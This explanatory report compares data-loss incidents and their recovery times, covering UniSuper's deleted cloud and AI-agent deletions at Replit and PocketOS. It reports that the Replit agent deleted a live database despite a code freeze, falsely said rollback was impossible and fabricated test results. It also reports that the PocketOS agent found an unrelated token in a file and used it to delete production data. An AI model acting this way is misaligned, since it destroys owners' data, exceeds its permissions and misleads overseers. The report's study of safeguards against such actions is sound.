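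The waiting period is now seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Delete a private cloud*. The virtual machines keep running during that time, but Google switches off the private cloud's public internet addresses, so its owner would probably notice quickly. If that waiting period had existed in 2024 and had covered expired terms, UniSuper might have been back online within hours.

### From the first alerts to full service

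The sources give different start dates for the outage. UniSuper posted its first public notice on 2 May, and TechSpot and Compton date the outage from that day. FST Media's *UniSuper systems back online after ‘unprecedented’ outage* says the outage reportedly affected members from the evening of 1 May. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) gives 29 April, possibly because UniSuper at first planned to show members their balances as of that date.

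The best evidence puts the start of the outage on 1 May. *Planning for the unplannable* (Wright, 2025) reports that Vijay Krishnan, UniSuper's head of information security, recalled the first alerts arriving at 2 a.m. that day. iTnews' *UniSuper points finger at Google Cloud for lengthy service outage* quotes the two companies' wording from 3 May and already describes a three-day outage. That date also matches UniSuper's later statement that it restored its systems within 14 days. Krishnan said the alerts built up gradually, so members may have lost access some hours after the first one.

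The alerts reached UniSuper's staff because the alerting system ran with a different provider. Atlassian's support tools, by contrast, relied on the customer records that its script deleted.

UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024), a dated log of the fund's announcements, shows how the services returned.

| Date in May 2024 | Progress |
|---|---|
| 3 May | UniSuper and Google say they cannot give a timetable |
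| 6 May | UniSuper says that members will be able to log in from 9 May |
| 9 May, midday | Members log in to the website and see current balances |
| 10 May | Members can request lump-sum withdrawals online |
| 13 May | The mobile app and online investment switches are working |
| 15 May | The retirement calculators return, completing the restoration |

Members could not log in for about eight and a half days after the first alert. The calculators were the last service to return and probably the least urgent, so the 14-day figure overstates how long most members lacked the services they needed.

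UniSuper kept investing during the outage because another company hosted the investment systems, and pension payments continued. But members could not check their balances or use the website to withdraw money or move it between investments, which matters when prices are changing. UniSuper accepted written requests during the outage and processed investment switches as if the website had been working. This was fair to members who sent a form, but it did not help those who gave up when they could not log in.

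Once the website was back, UniSuper warned members not to request a withdrawal online if they had already requested it on a form, because it might pay them twice. It also extended a deadline for insurance changes by a week. On 17 May it was still working through a backlog of requests, so some members were waiting for their money after every service had returned.

### Hundreds of machines to rebuild

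UniSuper had lost its servers as well as its data, whereas GitLab had lost one database and could copy it back to a server that still existed. UniSuper and Google Cloud said in a joint statement on 8 May that the restoration covered hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications (UniSuper, 2024).

Google Cloud said teams from both companies worked around the clock for several days to restore the private cloud, its network and security settings, the applications and the data. Much of this had to happen in order, because a virtual machine needs a server to run on and an application needs a network connection to its database. Security settings control which machines and people can connect to each other, so a mistake in them could block an application or expose members' records.

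This order matters more than the number of people available. Suppose 300 machines each took two hours to restore and check. That is 600 hours of work, or six hours each for 100 people. In practice, most of those people could not start until others had rebuilt the layer underneath.

Neither company published the amount of data or the time each step took, so the share of the outage spent copying data can't be calculated, as it can from DigitalOcean's figures. Data Center Dynamics reported in *Google Cloud accidentally deleted UniSuper's Private Cloud subscription* that the migration of UniSuper's testing and other non-production systems involved 1,900 virtual machines. That figure doesn't measure the loss, because the deletion left UniSuper's other private clouds at Google intact.

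About 100 UniSuper staff worked on the recovery, according to Wright. Krishnan said the fund had not kept its disaster recovery plan up to date and had never rehearsed a recovery involving its suppliers, many of which it turned out to need. It also had trouble working out which staff had the right skills and could cope with the pressure. An earlier cyberattack exercise helped, because staff had much the same task whether an attacker or a mistake had taken the systems down. Krishnan praised the board for not pressing the teams to say when they would finish.

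### Was any data lost?

In May 2024 UniSuper and Google said backups had "minimised data loss", which suggests some data was lost. In UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025), the fund's chief technology officer, Steve McGregor, said no member data had been lost.

Both statements could be true of different stages. On 6 May UniSuper planned to show balances as of 29 April, which suggests that its first usable copy was from about then, up to two days before the deletion. By 9 May it could show current balances, except for transactions it had not yet processed. McGregor said the backups had restored both system images and transaction data, so the engineers may have loaded an older image and then added the later transactions. However, 29 April may have been the last date for which UniSuper had calculated balances, and nobody published the age of the backups.

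FST Media had reported that data loss was likely because UniSuper did not seem to have a complete outside backup ready to use. McGregor later contradicted that prediction, summarising an audit by an independent firm. Outsiders cannot check his claim because the fund published only its own summary of the audit.

### What Google deleted and which copies survived

The vague wording of the joint statement of 8 May misled many readers. The two chief executives said that Google had deleted UniSuper's "Private Cloud subscription", and that this had removed the copies UniSuper kept in "two geographies" to protect against outages. They credited the recovery to backups held with "an additional service provider" and did not mention any backups at Google.

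Many news outlets concluded that Google had deleted everything. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* said the fund had lost its "cloud accounts". PC Gamer's *Always keep backups* and ITPro's *‘Multi-cloud all the way’* reported that Google had deleted the whole account and the backups in it. The Pragmatic Engineer wrote that the deletion covered two regions and that UniSuper could restore its services only because it had a backup outside Google.

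Google's statement of 24 May contradicts each of these claims. Google said the deletion removed one of UniSuper's several private clouds, which ran across two zones (separate sets of data centres) in a single region. The deletion did not affect UniSuper's account, its projects, its other private clouds or the backups it kept in Google's file-storage service in the same region. Google said that these backups, together with backup software from another company, were "instrumental" in the recovery.

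TechSpot opened its article with the claim, attributed to UniSuper, that the deletion had erased the backups, then acknowledged further down that Google disputed it. The joint statement said that the deletion had removed the duplicate system, which the outlets seem to have mistaken for a backup. It did not say that the Google backups were gone.

Other evidence supports Google's account, although Google had a reason to show that its storage had not failed. UniSuper added a note to the joint statement saying that Google's account "builds upon and clarifies" that statement. Krishnan said the fund had backups with Google and two other providers. Before Google published its account, Compton had noticed that Google Cloud has no unit called a "geography" and suggested that the two copies were probably halves of one private cloud in a single region.

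It is less clear which backups contributed most to the recovery. Google's account mentions another company's software but not the copies held by other providers, whereas UniSuper's audit summary calls its backups across several clouds "crucial". In June 2024, iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls* added a note that both organisations now wanted to emphasise the role of backups inside Google Cloud. UniSuper probably used both sets. The copies at Google also survived, so the claim that only an outside copy saved the fund is wrong or at least unproven.

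The early explanations also made the cause sound more complicated than it was. On 7 May Google blamed a "combination of rare issues", including a previously unknown software bug. Its later account describes only the blank field and the default that followed, so the default was probably the bug. Compton initially suspected that UniSuper's own staff were largely at fault, but withdrew this once the details came out. Google's admission of fault is convincing because it had no reason to accept blame for its customer's mistake.

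### Two sites under one administrative record

UniSuper's use of two zones was a sensible protection against physical accidents, such as the fire at its Port Melbourne data centre that caused an outage in 2017. Google Cloud's *VMware Engine stretched private clouds* describes a stretched private cloud as one system that runs across two zones more than 10 kilometres apart and can survive the complete failure of either. Google did not use that name for UniSuper's system, but its description of the system matches.

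Both halves still belonged to one private cloud, with one entry in Google's records and one end date, so the system deleted them together when the term expired. The backups in Google's file storage were in the same region, but they survived because they were not part of the private cloud.

The copies with other providers would have mattered more if Google had closed the whole account, as the press believed it had. In 2026 Google did block the account of Railway, a cloud infrastructure company, and took its service offline, which led The Pragmatic Engineer to republish its article. In some of the deletions attributed to AI agents in 2025 and 2026, one command removed both the data and its backups.

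On 3 June 2024 Australia's financial regulator, APRA, wrote to the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. *Security and adequacy of backups* (2024) said that no single account or person should be able to change or delete both production and its backups. iTnews read this as a veiled response to UniSuper, but APRA did not make that connection and presented the letter as advice about cyberattacks.

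UniSuper's backups passed that test in this accident, since the process that deleted production could not reach them. The regulator had also found that companies were not doing enough to test whether they could recover from their backups in an acceptable time, and this criticism was closer to the fund's actual weakness. Krishnan now advises companies to rehearse losing their entire cloud provider, which UniSuper had not rehearsed before May 2024.

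## Replit, PocketOS and The Challenge Sverige, 2025 and 2026: deletions attributed to AI agents

In July 2025 an AI agent on Replit, an online service for building software, deleted a customer's live database. In April 2026 another agent deleted the disk that held the database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Both owners at first believed their data was gone for good, but got it back within days. In October 2026 a Swedish production company lost a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster said a person was responsible. Editors now have to cut the season again.

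### A code freeze made of instructions

Replit's customers describe the software they want in a chat, and an AI agent writes the code, runs it and manages the database. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, blogged about the service on 12 July 2025, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He worked with the agent for nine days on a web app that ran entirely on Replit, according to a Fast Company article based on an interview with Replit's chief executive and quoted in a Spanish blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

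On 18 July Lemkin wrote on X that Replit had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The freeze seems to have consisted only of instructions to the agent. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, records that the agent was repeatedly told not to make changes. According to SFist (2025), one instruction was to show all proposed changes before making them. Such instructions influence which commands a language model produces, but they don't remove the agent's permission to write to the database. Without that permission, the deletion would have failed whatever command the agent sent.

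Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, and wrote that this should never be possible. In 2017 an automated test at DigitalOcean also reached a production database, but only because an engineer had entered the wrong credentials. Replit's normal setup apparently gave the agent access to production, since Masad promised to separate the development and production databases only after the deletion.

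### The rollback that the agent called impossible

According to The Stack, the agent told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that restored an app and its database to a checkpoint, an earlier saved state of the whole project. The AI Incident Database lists the agent's claim as incorrect, and Fast Company reported that Replit was able to recover the data.

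Recovery took about a week at most. Lemkin posted on a Friday, and the Fast Company article, which already reported the recovery, placed the deletion "late last week". The restored records most likely came from the checkpoint. Its age is unclear, so the data-loss window is unknown.

Copying can't have taken much of that time. Even if the roughly 2,400 records took up 10 kilobytes each, they would total 24 megabytes, which a system copying at 100 megabytes a second would move in about a quarter of a second. Most of the delay must have come from working out whether a usable copy existed and how to restore it, and the agent's answer made that harder.

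Nobody has established why the agent gave the wrong answer. One possible reason is that language models learn from database manuals and forum posts, which often describe deletions as permanent. Checkpoints were a feature of Replit's platform, and an agent that had not looked them up could easily have said the same.

A false report of permanent loss can cause further damage. The longer a customer keeps building on the damaged app, the more work a later rollback erases. A customer who gives up and deletes the project might lose the checkpoints too. The mistaken announcement about the Sidekick data had also caused customers extra work, but the companies had at least examined the servers before making it.

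The agent also reportedly fabricated data and test results. This made it a poor tool for checking the restored copy, since an owner needs to know that the tests ran and that the records describe real people.

Replit offered Lemkin a refund and said it would improve its rollback feature and separate the development and production databases. Separating them deals with the cause, because an agent that can reach only a development copy cannot delete production data. Better rollback will help only customers who know the feature exists, and some will rely on the agent to tell them.

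### A token created for web addresses

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, the cloud company whose account Google blocked in 2026. PocketOS was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, an AI coding program, on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a long post on X the next day.

According to Crane, the deletion went as follows:

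1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a disk attached to a customer's service.
3. It had no credential for this, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service.

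The volume held the production database. Crane said the request also deleted the volume's backups and that the whole deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove customers' web addresses. Crane said that nothing in Railway's process warned him that it could also delete disks, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. Railway largely accepted this. Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published on Railway's blog, that the token had access to everything in the account, the broadest of four levels. He wrote that a narrower level existed but that the process did not make it obvious which one to pick.

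A narrower token might not have been enough. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's tokens can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and a customer can narrow a project token to a single environment such as staging. These levels limit where a token works but not which actions it can take there. A token confined to staging would have protected production, but PocketOS presumably needed to manage the web addresses of its live service, and a token for the live project might still have been able to delete the live disk. A fourth level, for outside apps that act for a user, does limit the kinds of action.

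### Soft delete on the website only

Railway already had a soft delete for volumes, which gave customers who deleted one through the website 48 hours to undo it. An earlier post by Abdelwahab described software that delayed the deletion by default. But a request through the API deleted the volume immediately, with no undo.

The website's waiting period therefore protected people who clicked the wrong button, but scripts and agents mostly used the API, which had no waiting period. Railway had designed the API for deployment scripts, whose writers decide in advance what to delete. An agent chooses its commands as it goes, so its deletions need a waiting period at least as much as a person's do.

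In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer had already reported losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and asked whether Railway had a snapshot or backup from before the accident. A Railway employee replied that an API request deleted a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the website.

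### Three days to recover the data

PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. The company restored its service from older data after an outage of more than 30 hours, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. Meanwhile, the rental companies rebuilt their bookings from calendars, e-mails and records from Stripe, an online payment service.

A payment record shows who paid and how much, but may not show which car the customer reserved or when they planned to collect it. Rebuilding bookings from payment records therefore takes judgement as well as time, and the work fell on PocketOS's customers as much as on PocketOS.

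On 27 April Crane announced that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had told him the company had recovered the data. Railway had at first indicated that it could not recover the database or its backups, but the data came back "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

The recovery took about three days, counted until the missing data returned. PocketOS may have needed a little longer to finish, because the recovered database could not contain bookings made after the deletion. Someone would have had to add those and remove any duplicates the rental companies had created by hand. Neither company described this work.

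If Railway had not found a newer copy, PocketOS would have lost three months of data, compared with six hours at GitLab. The backups PocketOS relied on were attached to the volume, so the same request removed them from view.

### Which copy Railway restored

Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps both backups that customers can schedule themselves and "disaster backups" of every customer's data, which it stores at another site in case a data centre fails. He said the deletion request had made the customer's scheduled backups "look unavailable" on the website, which implies that they still existed. He did not say which kind the company restored.

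A later exchange on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, suggests that Railway used its own copy. A reply to another customer says that Railway maintains safeguards for deletions of whole volumes and restored PocketOS from a snapshot. A snapshot best fits the disaster backups, but PocketOS's own backups may also have been snapshots.

Railway says PocketOS has all its data, so either the last snapshot was very recent or the loss was too small for anyone to mention. This claim comes from the company that deleted the data, but Crane had criticised Railway at length two days earlier and then thanked it publicly, so much data is unlikely to still be missing.

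Railway's success also makes its answer of 13 April harder to explain. The employee said that the same API request had permanently deleted another customer's volume, yet Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up any. That volume may have had no usable copy. Support staff may also not have known about the disaster backups, or may not have regarded them as a service for customers who had made a mistake.

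Publicity may have helped PocketOS. Abdelwahab opened his post by assuming that readers had already seen Crane's account on X or Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The customer of 13 April had only a support thread. Two cases are too few to show that Railway treats widely publicized complaints differently, but it is risky for a small company to plan its recovery around a copy that its supplier may decline to look for.

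### What the agents wrote about themselves

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it and published the answer, which he called a written confession. According to Particle News, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, broken explicit rules against taking destructive actions without approval, and not checked how volumes were divided between staging and production. In Lemkin's case, the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment".

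These texts are poor evidence of what caused the deletions. When a language model is asked why it broke a rule, it bases its answer mainly on the conversation so far, which contains the rule, the command and an angry question. Given those inputs, it is likely to write an apology that lists the broken rules, whether or not that apology describes the process that produced the command. "Panicked" is a word people use to explain their own mistakes, and nobody has shown that it refers to anything that happened inside Replit's model.

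Some of the statements in the agent's confession can be checked. Crane could compare the list of broken rules with the instructions he had given, and Railway's records show which token the agent used and what it requested. The claim that the agent guessed is plausible because it was working on staging and deleted a production disk, but the request is better evidence of that than the confession.

Abdelwahab's explanation was that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that this interpretation can drift. Railway could not confirm this from its records either, because it could see the request but not the model's reasons for sending it. Railway also had an interest in presenting the deletion as the agent's mistake, just as Crane had an interest in blaming his two suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data came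 back.

Lemkin and Crane both wrongly believed their data was gone, Lemkin because of the agent's answer and Crane because of Railway's website and first replies. Both would have done better to ask the supplier's engineers to search for every copy before accepting the loss.

### What Railway's new waiting period covers

Within days, Railway changed its API so that a volume deletion takes effect only after 48 hours, and it also delayed the deletion of the attached backups. An employee confirmed the two-day period to a customer who asked after reading Crane's post (sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). If the change had been in place on 24 April, PocketOS could probably have undone the deletion as soon as someone noticed it.

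The waiting period protects a disk, but not the data inside a database on that disk. In the forum exchange about a dropped schema, the customer, who runs a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada, had run a command that deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer had no scheduled backups and asked Railway for the same recovery PocketOS had received. The reply called the two accidents "very different scenarios" because PocketOS's deletion had affected the infrastructure, while this one had happened inside the database.

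Lemkin's loss was of the second kind, since Replit's agent deleted data from a database, so Railway's new waiting period would not have helped him. An agent with a database password can still empty every table on Railway, and the customer's recovery would then depend on backups made before the command ran.

Abdelwahab also recommended that customers connect their agents through Railway's own tools. One of these uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach, and offers only a fixed set of actions. He claimed that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that is true at most of an agent with no other access to Railway. The PocketOS agent used a token it found in a file, and an agent connected through the safer tool could do the same if the customer leaves such a token on the same computer.

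Railway had not finished redesigning how it issues tokens when it published the post. Until it does, customers have to search their files for old tokens and replace the broad ones with narrower ones. One forum user thought PocketOS's mistake was to leave a production key "in a random file". That criticism is fair, but Crane believed the key could only change web addresses.

### A finished season deleted in Sweden

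*The Challenge Sverige* is the Swedish version of an American show in which reality-television personalities compete in hard physical challenges. The production company Mastiff had finished editing the second season, and the broadcaster TV4 planned to show it from 22 November 2026. On 14 October the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the edited season had been lost and that TV4 had postponed the premiere to 2027.

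*TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that, according to the newspaper's anonymous sources, Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edited material, and the agent had deleted the whole project with no way to restore it. No published account identifies the agent's task, the model it used or the command it ran. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* suggested that the agent may have been managing files, a guess based on its apparent permission to delete them.

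TV4's explanation changed during the day. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* gives the order:

- A press officer said that a technical failure had removed the edited material, and TV4 said that it knew nothing about an AI agent. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment and referred questions to TV4.
- Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, then said that no AI agent had acted independently. She added that most production companies now use AI in their work, but that the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed.
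- At about three in the afternoon, TV4 said that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, and not AI, to be the cause.

This order explains why news reports disagree about how firmly TV4 denied the story. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reported that Lindqvist had not entirely ruled out AI, a fair reading of her first statement. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reported her later statement that the claim was untrue. TV4's own news department had repeated the newspaper's claim before she called it untrue.

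On 19 October, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported the same position, that a person had made a mistake, no AI was involved and a backup had failed. TV4 kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Agent or human error

Neither version has strong public evidence. *Aftonbladet*'s sources are anonymous, and although they may have worked on the show, readers can't tell whether they saw the deletion or heard about it from colleagues. TV4's denial comes from named people, and TV4 says it investigated. But it commissioned the show and probably had to rely on Mastiff for much of its information. It announced its finding within hours of the first news reports. That would be quick for an investigation that started that morning, but TV4 may have started earlier, since it already knew it had to postpone the show.

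The two explanations also overlap. If an employee gave an agent access to the server and a badly worded task, a company could reasonably call the result human error. Lindqvist's first statement was consistent with this because it denied only that an agent had acted independently, but the later statement ruled it out by saying that no AI was involved. On the published evidence, the deletion should be listed as attributed to an agent, with that attribution disputed. Headlines that treated the agent's role as established went further than the reporting, as did the headline that denied it.

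The facts that determined the recovery are the same in both versions. The edited season was deleted, Mastiff's backup did not work, and the raw footage survived. Pixar's backup tapes had also failed when the studio needed them for *Toy Story 2*.

The footage survived, so nobody had to film the competition again. Lindqvist said that the raw material made the loss "no problem", apart from the lost time. The editors lost their choices of which moments to use and in what order, and have to make them again. Editing programs usually store such choices in project files that are tiny compared with the video, so a separate copy might have saved much of the work at very little cost.

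*Aftonbladet* wrote that several hundred days of work had been lost and that several hundred people would now have to work on the show, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Those figures don't easily explain a premiere delayed until the next year. If both figures were 300, each person would have one day of work. Perhaps a few editors have to do most of the work in sequence, or the newspaper's figures are imprecise.

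The recovery was still under way when TV4 gave its account. TV4 has not announced a new date, but even a premiere on 1 January 2027 would come 40 days later than planned and 79 days after the loss became public. That would be longer than the Sidekick recovery, as far as that was measured, though viewers would be without only a television programme during that time.

### Deletions of personal files

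Agents have also deleted files on individuals' computers. In September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 files from a developer's personal project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar. That is about 466 files a second, twice the average rate of the script at Kyoto University. TechRadar did not report any recovery.

Tom's Hardware's report on the Swedish season also mentions that Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's entire hard drive and that Claude deleted a developer's whole production setup.

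The legal scholar William Baude restored his deleted notes from Dropbox in November 2026. Dropbox copies a user's files to its servers and normally repeats deletions, as a replica does, but it keeps deleted files for a limited time.

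## What recovery depended on

These are the eleven cases in order of date. Recovery time includes the period before anyone noticed the loss.

| Case | Data deleted | Length of deletion | Time to notice | Best surviving copy and its age | Recovery time | Permanent loss | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixar, 1998 | 90% of a film's 10 GB of files | Probably minutes | Minutes | Home computer, 2 weeks old | 9 to 12 days | Several percent of the files or more | Finding out that the first restore was faulty |
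| Sidekick, 2009 | Phone data on a service with about a million users (storage failure) | Unknown | Probably hours | Data on the failed servers, at most a day old | At least 46 days | Some customers' data | Returning data to each customer |
| Google Music, 2012 | About 600,000 songs | Up to 30 days | 29 days | Offline tapes, ages varied | Over 6 weeks | Unknown, possibly some uploads | Noticing |
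| GitLab, 2017 | 300 GB database | 1 or 2 seconds | Seconds | Snapshot made for a test, 6 hours old | 18 h 47 min | 6 hours of work | Copying |
| DigitalOcean, 2017 | Main database | Unknown | 3 minutes from first alert | Delayed replica, nothing missing | 4 h 56 min | None | Copying and loading |
| Kyoto University, 2021 | 77 TB, 34 million files | 43 hours | Up to 43 hours | Second disk system for 10 groups, probably current; none for 4 | Unpublished | 28 TB | Unknown |
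| Atlassian, 2022 | 883 customer sites | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to first complaint, 75 to the cause | Backups, 5 minutes old | 12 days 14 h | 5 minutes of work | Rebuilding sites in a shared system |
| UniSuper, 2024 | Private cloud with hundreds of machines | Unknown | Probably hours | Backups with several providers, perhaps 2 days old | 14 days (8.5 to log in) | None, according to the fund | Probably rebuilding |
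| Replit, 2025 | About 2,400 records | Probably seconds | Unknown | Probably a checkpoint, age unknown | A week at most | Unknown | Finding a copy |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Production disk | 9 seconds | Unknown | Supplier's snapshot, apparently recent | About 3 days | None reported | Finding a copy |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, 2026 | Edited television season | Unknown | Unknown | Raw footage only | Unfinished | The edit | Editing again |

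### The amount deleted

The amount of data is a poor guide to recovery time. For Google Music, Google read 1.5 petabytes from tape and had nearly all of it on disk within three days of the request. Pixar needed 9 to 12 days to recover its film, which was about 1/150,000 that size. Replit's customer may have lost only a few dozen megabytes and waited up to a week, while GitLab restored 300 gigabytes in less than a day.

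Recovery can be slow even when engineers don't restore any data. Pantheon, a company that hosts websites, once deleted some of its customers' development databases through a fault in a routine for replacing servers. Its engineers received an alert almost six hours later and took another 14 hours and 40 minutes to bring all the databases back online. The databases were empty, and customers then had to refill them from a backup or another environment.

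The number of separate pieces to restore is a better guide to recovery time than the number of bytes. GitLab and DigitalOcean each restored one database within a day. Pixar had 30,000 files to check by hand, UniSuper had hundreds of machines to restore, Atlassian had 883 sites, and the Sidekick's owners had to return data to customers one by one. All four took more than a week. The Replit and PocketOS deletions each hit a single database, but recovery still took days, mostly because people didn't know that a usable copy existed.

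### Whether the data came back

The Kyoto deletion is the clearest test of whether recovery depended on an independent copy. Ten of the 14 research groups could restore their files from a backup and four could not, according to Kyoto University. The company, staff, equipment and accident were the same for all 14, so having a backup very likely determined which groups recovered their files.

The same split appears in two other cases. Google recovered songs only where a tape, the shop or the customer held a copy. In Sweden, the raw footage survived but the edit was lost.

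In seven of the eleven cases (all but DigitalOcean, Atlassian, UniSuper and Replit), the formal backup that the owner was relying on failed at least in part.

Pixar, GitLab and Google all recovered data from copies that nobody had made for recovery. This was partly luck, but it may also have helped that people were already using these copies. Galyn Susman worked on hers and GitLab's developers ran tests on theirs, so they would probably have noticed a serious fault early. Nobody had any reason to open the formal backups until they needed them. Google compares a broken backup to a light bulb that has already failed, which nobody discovers until they try the switch.

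Someone also has to know that the copy exists. The Sidekick, Replit and PocketOS data was all wrongly reported lost, and the same thing can happen within one team. In March 2019 the University of Cambridge lost data from the GitLab system it runs for its staff and students. According to its *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report*, confusion about the order of events meant staff found a later backup only about an hour after the accident. By then the database histories had diverged, so they could not simply swap the later backup in. The live site lost almost 22 hours of data. The university restored the later backup, which was missing only the last 11 minutes, to a separate test system.

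The age of a copy mostly determines how much work is lost and has little effect on recovery time. Atlassian had one of the freshest copies in the table and one of the slowest recoveries. An old copy adds time only if the owner tries to recover the missing work, as Pixar did by combining three sources. The owner can also restart early without it, as PocketOS did.

Whether data was recovered arguably can't be separated from how long recovery took. Google's chapter describes an unnamed provider that announced its customers' data was gone and recovered it days later, by which time many had set up new accounts elsewhere. The details closely match the Sidekick affair. Google concludes that data people can't reach for too long is effectively the same as no data, and suggests 24 hours as a starting point for "too long" in its own office programs. Among these cases, only GitLab and DigitalOcean are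 known to have met this strict standard, and Google Music did not.

Late recovery still has value. A customer who has replaced a phone number may still want the photos, and a research group can use its results a month later. Late recovery is least useful for services that people need every day.

### How long it took

DigitalOcean and Atlassian both had planned, nearly current copies and permanently lost almost no data, but DigitalOcean recovered in about five hours and Atlassian took about 60 times as long. DigitalOcean needed to restore one whole database and had a copy of it. Atlassian had backups of whole data stores, each shared by many customers, and needed to restore only some of the customers in each.

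UniSuper had a similar mismatch. Its backups held machine images and transactions, but the deletion had also removed the private cloud that the machines ran on.

Identifiers and links are part of the same problem, because they join the pieces together. Atlassian's recovery sped up only when the company stopped changing them. But reconnecting the pieces isn't always slow. Google's program for measuring the damage had already listed the broken references, which probably made it easier to match the songs on the tapes to their owners.

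Recovery can take longer if checks are too light, as at Pixar, or if checking becomes the slowest step, as at Atlassian. UniSuper said on 10 May that its mobile app was still going through "rigorous testing", and the app came back on 13 May (UniSuper's log of announcements). The three extra days seem reasonable because the website was already working.

Checks are faster if the owner built them before the accident. Google Drive regularly compares the contents of stored files with the folder listings and can repair mismatches automatically. Google says that in 2013 this let engineers wait until Monday to fix a fault that could have become an emergency. Gmail's checks detect inconsistent data within 24 hours but use a significant part of its computing capacity. Google says most small teams that work fast don't have the resources to build such a system.

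A quick response to a sudden deletion often made little difference. GitLab's engineer stopped the command after a second or two, which saved 1.5% of the database but no recovery time, because the team still had to restore all of it. The 10% that Pixar rescued didn't help much either. At Atlassian, a faster response shortened recovery because the team had to rebuild only the sites the script had reached.

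With slow deletions, backups can expire before anyone notices the loss. Atlassian kept its backups for 30 days. If one of its scripts had deleted data as quietly as Google Music's pipeline did, and nobody had complained for 29 days, the company would have had one day left to restore the first data it lost.

The evidence on rehearsal comes mainly from Google. In February 2011 Gmail lost a significant amount of users' mail, and Google restored it from tape, the first time it had used that system on a large scale for live customer data. Because engineers had simulated the situation many times, they could estimate at the start how long the work would take. They finished within several hours of that estimate, with more than 99% of the data back before the deadline (Google). The outage was still long, as Google's chapter refers to four days.

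Rehearsal made the Gmail recovery predictable and probably shorter, though it still took a long time. UniSuper, a pension fund, had never rehearsed losing a cloud provider and could give no timetable two days into its outage. Google also had a specialist tape team and far more spare machines than UniSuper, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from rehearsal.

Copying speed determined the recovery time only at GitLab and DigitalOcean, where the owner knew which copy to use and could restore it whole.

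One way to rank these factors is to estimate how much time each owner would have saved by getting one thing right.

| Source of delay | Case | Time it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting data and returning it to its owners | Sidekick | At least 33 days |
| | Atlassian | About 8 or 9 days |
| Not noticing | Google Music | 29 days |
| A fault in the restored copy | Pixar | 4 to 7 days |
| Not knowing about a usable copy | Replit | Up to a week |
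| | PocketOS | Up to 3 days |
| Slow copying | GitLab | About 16 hours |
| | DigitalOcean | Under 5 hours |

These are upper estimates. The Atlassian figure assumes that the company's faster method was ready on the first day and worked at the rate it reached in the last few days, when the remaining sites were smaller. The Sidekick figure counts all the time after Microsoft announced that it had the data.

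Reconnection ranks first among the factors that affected recovery time. Late noticing ranks second because it was decisive only once, though that case was one of the longest. Bad restores and copies nobody knew about added days, and slow copying added hours. Rehearsal has no separate row because it shortens the other delays. Whether the data comes back at all depends most on having an independent copy, then on whether that copy works and whether anyone knows about it.

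Faster disks and networks are therefore the right purchase for a company in DigitalOcean's position and a poor one for a company in Atlassian's.

### The ratio of recovery to deletion

Atlassian's script ran for 23 minutes. Atlassian restored the last site 12 days and 14 hours after the script started, which is about 790 times as long as the deletion took.

The ratio of recovery time to deletion time was very different in other cases. GitLab's command ran for at most about two seconds and its outage lasted 67,620 seconds, a ratio of at least about 34,000. PocketOS's ratio was about 29,000. Google Music's was about 1.5, because the deletions went on for up to a month.

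By this measure GitLab did more than 40 times worse than Atlassian, yet its recovery took one-sixteenth as long. The ratio depends mostly on how fast the deletion ran, so it is a poor way to compare how well two companies recovered. It does help explain why stopping a deletion by hand rarely works. Staff who need ten minutes to react can interrupt a script that runs for 23 minutes, but not one that runs for nine seconds.

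Atlassian's script deleted one site every 1.6 seconds, and the faster restoration method took 12 hours per site, about 27,000 times as long. The overall ratio was only 790 because Atlassian restored many sites at once. It restored 771 sites in three to four days at about 12 hours each, so an average of roughly 100 to 125 restorations must have been in progress at a time.
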